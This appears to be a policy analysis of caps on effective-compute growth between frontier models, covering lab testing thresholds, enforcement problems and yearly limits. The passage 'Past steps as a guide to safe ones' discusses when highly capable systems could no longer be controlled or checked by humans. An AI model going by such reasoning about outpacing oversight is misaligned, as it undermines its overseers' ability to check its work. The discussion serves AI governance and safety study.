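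models needed = log S ÷ log c, rounded up

A 325x step under a 10x cap takes three models, because log₁₀(325) ÷ log₁₀(10) is 2.51 ÷ 1, which rounds up to 3. The first model reaches 10x, the second reaches 100x, and the third covers the remaining 3.25x. The count includes the final model, so two of the three are intermediate.

The table uses the spreadsheet's 325x and 948x for the first two steps and the earlier central estimates for the rest. The numbers in brackets come from the low and high ends of each step's range. All the counts are new calculations.

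| Step | 2x cap | 4x cap | 10x cap | 100x cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, 325x (95x to 950x) | 9 (7 to 10) | 5 (4 to 5) | 3 (2 to 3) | 2 (1 to 2) |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, 948x (200x to 6,000x) | 10 (8 to 13) | 5 (4 to 7) | 3 (3 to 4) | 2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, 30x (6x to 160x) | 5 (3 to 8) | 3 (2 to 4) | 2 (1 to 3) | 1 (1 to 2) |
| The same with reasoning, 300x (60x to 1,600x) | 9 (6 to 11) | 5 (3 to 6) | 3 (2 to 4) | 2 (1 to 2) |
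| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, 70x (16x to 300x) | 7 (4 to 9) | 4 (2 to 5) | 2 (2 to 3) | 1 (1 to 2) |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra (2x to 44x) | 1 to 6 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 |

The formula uses logarithms, so even large errors in the steps change the model counts only a little. Estimates of the step to GPT-4 span a factor of 30, but under a 10x cap the step takes three or four models anywhere in that range.

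The required wait between models matters more than the size of the cap. With a three-month wait and a 4x cap, OpenAI could have made the steps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 15 months each, less than the 16 and 33 months they actually took. Under a 2x cap with the same wait, GPT-3 would have taken 27 months, but GPT-4 could still have arrived in 30. With a one-year wait, even a 10x cap would have stretched each step to three years. With no required wait, a developer that released a new model every month could increase effective compute 4,096x in a year without breaking a 2x cap.

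Small caps also require more compute, because the developer has to train extra models. If each model uses c times the compute of the one before, all the earlier models together use at most 1 ÷ (c − 1) as much as the last one. They therefore add at most 100% to the last model's compute under a 2x cap, 33% under a 4x cap, 11% under a 10x cap and 1% under a 100x cap. These percentages are higher if better methods supply part of each step, since the training runs are then closer in size.

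### Thresholds that triggered tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used small effective-compute thresholds, but only to decide when to test a model, not to limit the size of the next model.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, committed it to a full round of tests for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown 4x since the last round. Anthropic also set a maximum time between rounds, which it lengthened from three months to six in October 2024, after finishing one round three days late. On the central estimates, effective compute has grown by nearly 15x a year since GPT-2. At that pace, 4x growth takes about six months, so the compute threshold and the six-month limit would trigger testing at about the same time.

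The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version, has no 4x trigger. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The separate analysis could catch a jump in ability that a compute threshold would miss, but Anthropic decides when one is needed.

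Effective compute still appears in the 2026 policy, in an example of AI progress doubling in speed. If compute and efficiency each grow 3x in a normal year, effective compute grows 9x, and in a year at double speed it would grow 81x. The October 2024 version instead used about 1,000x a year, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Both figures describe how fast progress might become if AI systems took over AI research. The policy calls for stronger safeguards at that point but does not cap growth.

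OpenAI chose a lower number. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company planned to run tests before, during and after training, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the plan, welcomed testing at every doubling. The 2x column in the table shows roughly how many rounds of tests this would have required in the past, including about ten between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

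The main text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer includes the 2x rule. OpenAI now tests every frontier model it plans to release externally, and smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. It explains that reasoning methods can unlock new abilities with less training, which lets it release models more often. OpenAI doesn't link this to dropping the 2x rule, but it would be a good reason to stop relying on compute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to cover the EU's AI Act, also notes that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on "specific legal compute thresholds".

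These policies restrict training or releasing dangerous models without enough protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. Under a rule like that, whether a step is allowed depends on the safeguards rather than the step's size, so a 1,000x step could be allowed and a 1.5x step forbidden.

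### A large gain below 4x

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's previous best model, had solved 38%. For each problem, the model had to fix a bug or add a feature in an existing open-source program from a written description. Anthropic reported that the new model was still below the 4x threshold for a full round of safety tests.

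One reader thought this showed that the 4x threshold was too large, since a model had nearly doubled its score on a realistic test without reaching it. The reader suggested that Anthropic predict such scores and reconsider the threshold if a model beat the prediction by 10% or more.

But a gain of this size is about what a 4x step should produce on some tests. At 9.2 points per OOM on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 4x is worth about 5.5 points. That would raise a score of 38% to about 65% on a benchmark as sensitive as ARC-AGI, but only to 49% on WeirdML, which separates models less sharply. So the coding result doesn't prove that Anthropic mismeasured the step, and a 4x cap would have allowed the same jump. A step that is small in effective compute can still produce a large gain in a particular skill, especially when the older model's score is near the middle of the scale.

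Another reader pointed out a way around a cap on raw compute. It starts with a model that has N parameters and follows the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N | 20N | 120N² |
| Second | N ÷ 3 | 180N | 360N² |
| Third | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² |

Each model uses three times the compute of the one before, so both steps are below 4x. But the second model is small and trained on far more text than is efficient, so it performs about as well as the first. All of the improvement comes with the third model, which uses nine times the compute of the first and is trained just as efficiently.

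A third reader replied that this works only with raw compute. If effective compute means the compute an efficient developer would need for the same performance, the first two models are equal and the last step is 9x, well over the threshold. That is the better definition, but this reader hadn't seen a detailed description of how Anthropic calculates effective compute. The method matters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its low price suggests it was smaller than Claude 3 Opus and trained on more text for its size. A law that sets a cap would have to specify how to calculate effective compute.

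### What one increment buys

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that an extra OOM of effective compute raises an AI system's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a human profession, while also allowing 3 times as many copies to run at 1.25 times the speed. If ability follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average is better than 84% of their colleagues.

This table applies his guess to a system that starts out level with the median professional.

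| Cap | OOMs | Standard deviations | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.3 | 0.4 | better than 64% |
| 4x | 0.6 | 0.7 | better than 76% |
| 10x | 1 | 1.2 | better than 88% |
| 100x | 2 | 2.4 | better than 99% |

His most direct evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people also take. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP Calculus, an average of 1.2. Since he puts GPT-4 at 1 to 1.5 OOMs above GPT-3.5, this is 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per OOM.

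Greenblatt finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's reasoning models. From o1-preview to o1 to o3, each model was about one standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming and competition mathematics. OpenAI said o3 used 10 times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably about the same size. But the increase was in reinforcement learning and, by Ord's figures, raised total training compute by only about 1.1x. Under a cap on total FLOP, a gain of a full standard deviation would have counted as almost no step.

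Two other comparisons give higher numbers. A person whose brain is about 12% (one standard deviation) larger than average has an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 such steps, which would add up to 6 standard deviations of IQ. Greenblatt lists several reasons why the right number may be lower, such as that a larger model also takes more compute to run, and settles on a range of 2 to 6 standard deviations.

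The other comparison is with AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it improved from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat better than the best. This suggests up to 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude, though perhaps only 1 if the program can't search through possible moves while it plays.

Greenblatt calls the post speculative and says his estimate has "huge error bars". He suspects the estimate overstates progress near the top of the human range. AI systems are also uneven, so one could be far better than any human at some parts of a job and still struggle with others. The exam evidence is the most relevant to the GPT series, but it covers only one step, and post-training may explain some of the gain.

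### Past steps as a guide to safe ones

The simplest argument for a generous cap is that the world has already coped with steps of 2 to 3 OOMs. If going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in one step caused no catastrophe, a 100x cap might seem cautious enough.

OpenAI's explanation of why its models were safe undermines this. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that until then its models' "own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to release. GPT-4 may have had 1,000 times the effective compute of GPT-3, but it was too weak to cause the kinds of disaster that OpenAI tests for. Another 1,000x step from a much stronger model could produce one that is able to cause them.

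Nobody chose the sizes of the past steps for safety. In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) divides the growth of training runs into two phases. In the first, developers keep spending more, and each dollar also buys more compute. In the second, developers are already spending as much as they are willing to, so growth must come mainly from cheaper computing. GPT-3 clearly belongs to the first phase, since spending rose about 50x from GPT-2. A cap based on steps from the first phase might never limit growth in the second.

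Gloor also describes an argument against limiting compute during the first phase. If developers reach their spending limit early, there is less room for sudden growth later, when models may be more dangerous. A cap that only holds back spending could let whoever breaks or outlasts it make a larger jump.

Equal steps may also become riskier as models improve. At Greenblatt's rate, in a profession of 2 million people, one OOM would move a system from the median to about 230,000th place, and plenty of people could still check its work. The same OOM would move a system in 63rd place past the best person in the field, and nobody could easily tell whether its hardest work was right.

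Greenblatt thinks that fairly ordinary methods probably couldn't control very large numbers of fast systems 6 standard deviations above the best humans. At 4 standard deviations, they might just be enough, given strict limits on the systems' speed and numbers and a lot of human checking. At his rate, the difference between 4 and 6 is about 1.7 OOMs (50x), so a developer working under a 100x cap could go from 4 to 6 in a single step. These are guesses built on guesses, but they show why a cap that was harmless for GPT-4 could be too loose later.

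Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that several outside testers found the model performed "qualitatively differently" from anything they had tried before. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed stronger protections against misuse for weapons, so it added them as a precaution.

This is an argument for a cap that tightens as models approach dangerous abilities, but it is hard to know when to tighten it. If regulators wait for clear evidence, the next step may already be too large, and if they act early, they give up benefits for little gain in safety.

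Those benefits are the main argument against small caps. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that delay has downsides, both for people alive now and for civilization's long-term security. Its author still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would restrain AI development quite a lot, especially as AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, and sees feasibility as the harder question.

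A cap would also have to cover all the leading developers to do much good. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same applies to a company that limits itself to 4x steps while its competitors take 100x steps.

### Checking a small cap

Outsiders couldn't have enforced a 2x or 4x cap on any of the past steps, because their estimates are too uncertain. If the true step is 4x and estimates can be off by a factor of four in either direction, an estimate could be anywhere from 1x to 16x. Outsiders can usually tell a 1,000x step from a 10x one, but they can't reliably tell 4x from 10x.

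An inspector with access to a developer's records could estimate the step much more precisely. The developer knows how many FLOP it used, so the remaining uncertainty is about methods. For two models three months apart, an 8-month halving time gives a multiplier of 1.3x, and the 5-to-14-month interval gives 1.2x to 1.5x. That range would be precise enough even for a 2x cap if methods improved smoothly.

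A single algorithmic improvement can exceed a 4x cap. Training models to reason, for example, was worth about 10x in effective compute on some tests. A developer that discovered another 10x improvement would have to train its next model with only 40% of the previous model's compute to stay under the cap, so it would have a strong incentive to report the improvement as 3x.

Inspectors could ask the developer to train small models with the old and new methods and compare the results. This is likely the best evidence anyone will get, but it could mislead them, because some gains grow or shrink with scale.

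Testing unfinished models is another partial solution. A developer could stop to test the model at each doubling of compute during a training run, as OpenAI planned in 2023, without training a separate model for every increment. But when Anthropic tested many snapshots of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, some did better on tests related to weapons and others on hacking or working independently, so Anthropic based its decision on all the scores together. Greenblatt also notes that scores from the middle of a training run can make progress look faster than it is, partly because developers change the training settings towards the end.

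For these reasons, 2x and 4x work better as triggers for a developer's own tests than as legal limits. A trigger that is slightly off wastes some of the developer's time or delays a test, but a legal limit that is off by the same amount could lead a regulator to block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

### Limits on yearly growth and on research

Some proposals would limit how fast AI develops without capping the step between models. The best specified is *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an essay from 2023. It proposes that the largest training runs should grow by no more than 0.2 OOMs a year until 2050, which is 58% a year or 100x a decade. The largest run allowed in year y is:

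limit = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (y − 2022)) FLOP

The limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the usual estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI couldn't have released GPT-4 until March 2029, by the essay's own figure of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit would first allow Astra's estimated pre-training compute sometime between 2036 and 2038.

The essay's author modelled the limit on the 2°C climate target, so that people could agree on it even if they had different reasons and preferred different policies. The starting date is in the past because, if the limit began on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser one could get it by dragging out the negotiations. The author also expected little to be lost, because the economy would need 5 to 10 years to adapt to something like ChatGPT anyway.

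A yearly limit stops developers from getting around the cap by releasing many small steps in quick succession. But this one is much stricter than it looks if it counts better methods. The essay would adjust a model's FLOP for any "major algorithmic innovation". If that included all algorithmic progress, and methods kept improving 2.8x a year, developers would have to cut their training compute by about 44% every year to keep effective compute growing at 58%. If methods improved by only 1.5x a year, developers could increase training compute by about 6% a year.

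One commenter suggested limiting the yearly improvement on a set of benchmarks instead. The author liked the idea of using benchmarks to adjust the compute limit, as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. This would avoid estimating each new method separately, though developers could deliberately score badly on the benchmarks.

Other commenters doubted that companies would accept the target, because every developer without a GPT-4 of its own would have had to stay behind OpenAI until 2029. The author compared this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which worked even though the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons. A commenter replied that those countries, unlike OpenAI, could threaten anyone who broke the rules.

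*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Felipe Calero, 2026) proposes limiting research itself. Calero starts from an estimate that final training runs use only about 10% of an AI company's research and development compute. A limit on training runs leaves the other 90% free for finding better methods, so it does little to slow algorithmic progress directly. Neither the essay nor Anthropic's 2026 policy caps the increase from one model to the next.

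Calero would therefore cap each company's total research compute per year and add a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. A separate limit on single training runs would prevent a company from putting its whole research budget into one run, about 10 times the size of its usual one. Regulators could raise the limits over time, and a company could earn a higher research cap by making a convincing case that it can manage faster progress safely.

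A cap on research compute would target the speed of progress, which a per-model cap by itself doesn't control. It would also cover work that never leads to a public release. But research compute is harder to measure than the compute used in a training run, because companies spread it over thousands of experiments. They could also evade the cap by splitting into several firms or labeling research as ordinary customer use. And if the cap only affects the leaders, their competitors will catch up, which makes some risks worse.

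Calero also warns that any long slowdown creates an overhang. Chips and methods keep improving while the limits hold models back, so building a model beyond the limit becomes cheaper and more rewarding. Calero objects to a six-month pause for the same reason, since developers would quickly make up much of the lost progress afterward. Raising limits in gradual steps reduces the overhang somewhat. A per-model cap could do the same, since it always allows another step, but only if the wait between models is short enough for developers to keep most of the gains from better hardware.
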